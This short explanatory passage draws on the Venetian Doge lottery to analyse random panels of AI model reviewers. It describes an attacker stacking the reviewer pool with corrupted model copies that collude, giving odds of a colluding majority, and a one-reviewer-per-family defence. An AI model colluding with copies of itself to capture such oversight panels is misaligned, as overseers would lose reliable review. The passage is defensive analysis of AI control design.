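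Choosing who enters the pool is the other decisive step. The Venetian lottery drew only from families with a seat on the Great Council. In 1297, the Republic made it harder for new families to join, and 70 of the 75 Doges elected under the procedure came from families that already belonged. In the reviewer example, an attacker who can add ten corrupted copies of a model to the list of 30 raises the number of colluders from 6 out of 30 to 16 out of 40. Their chance of a majority on a panel of five then rises from 4.1% to 31%, even if the draw is fair.

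Venice prevented this kind of stacking by barring two members of the same family from sitting in the same group of electors. A rule of one reviewer per model family would limit the ten copies to one seat, but the operator would have to know that they were copies.
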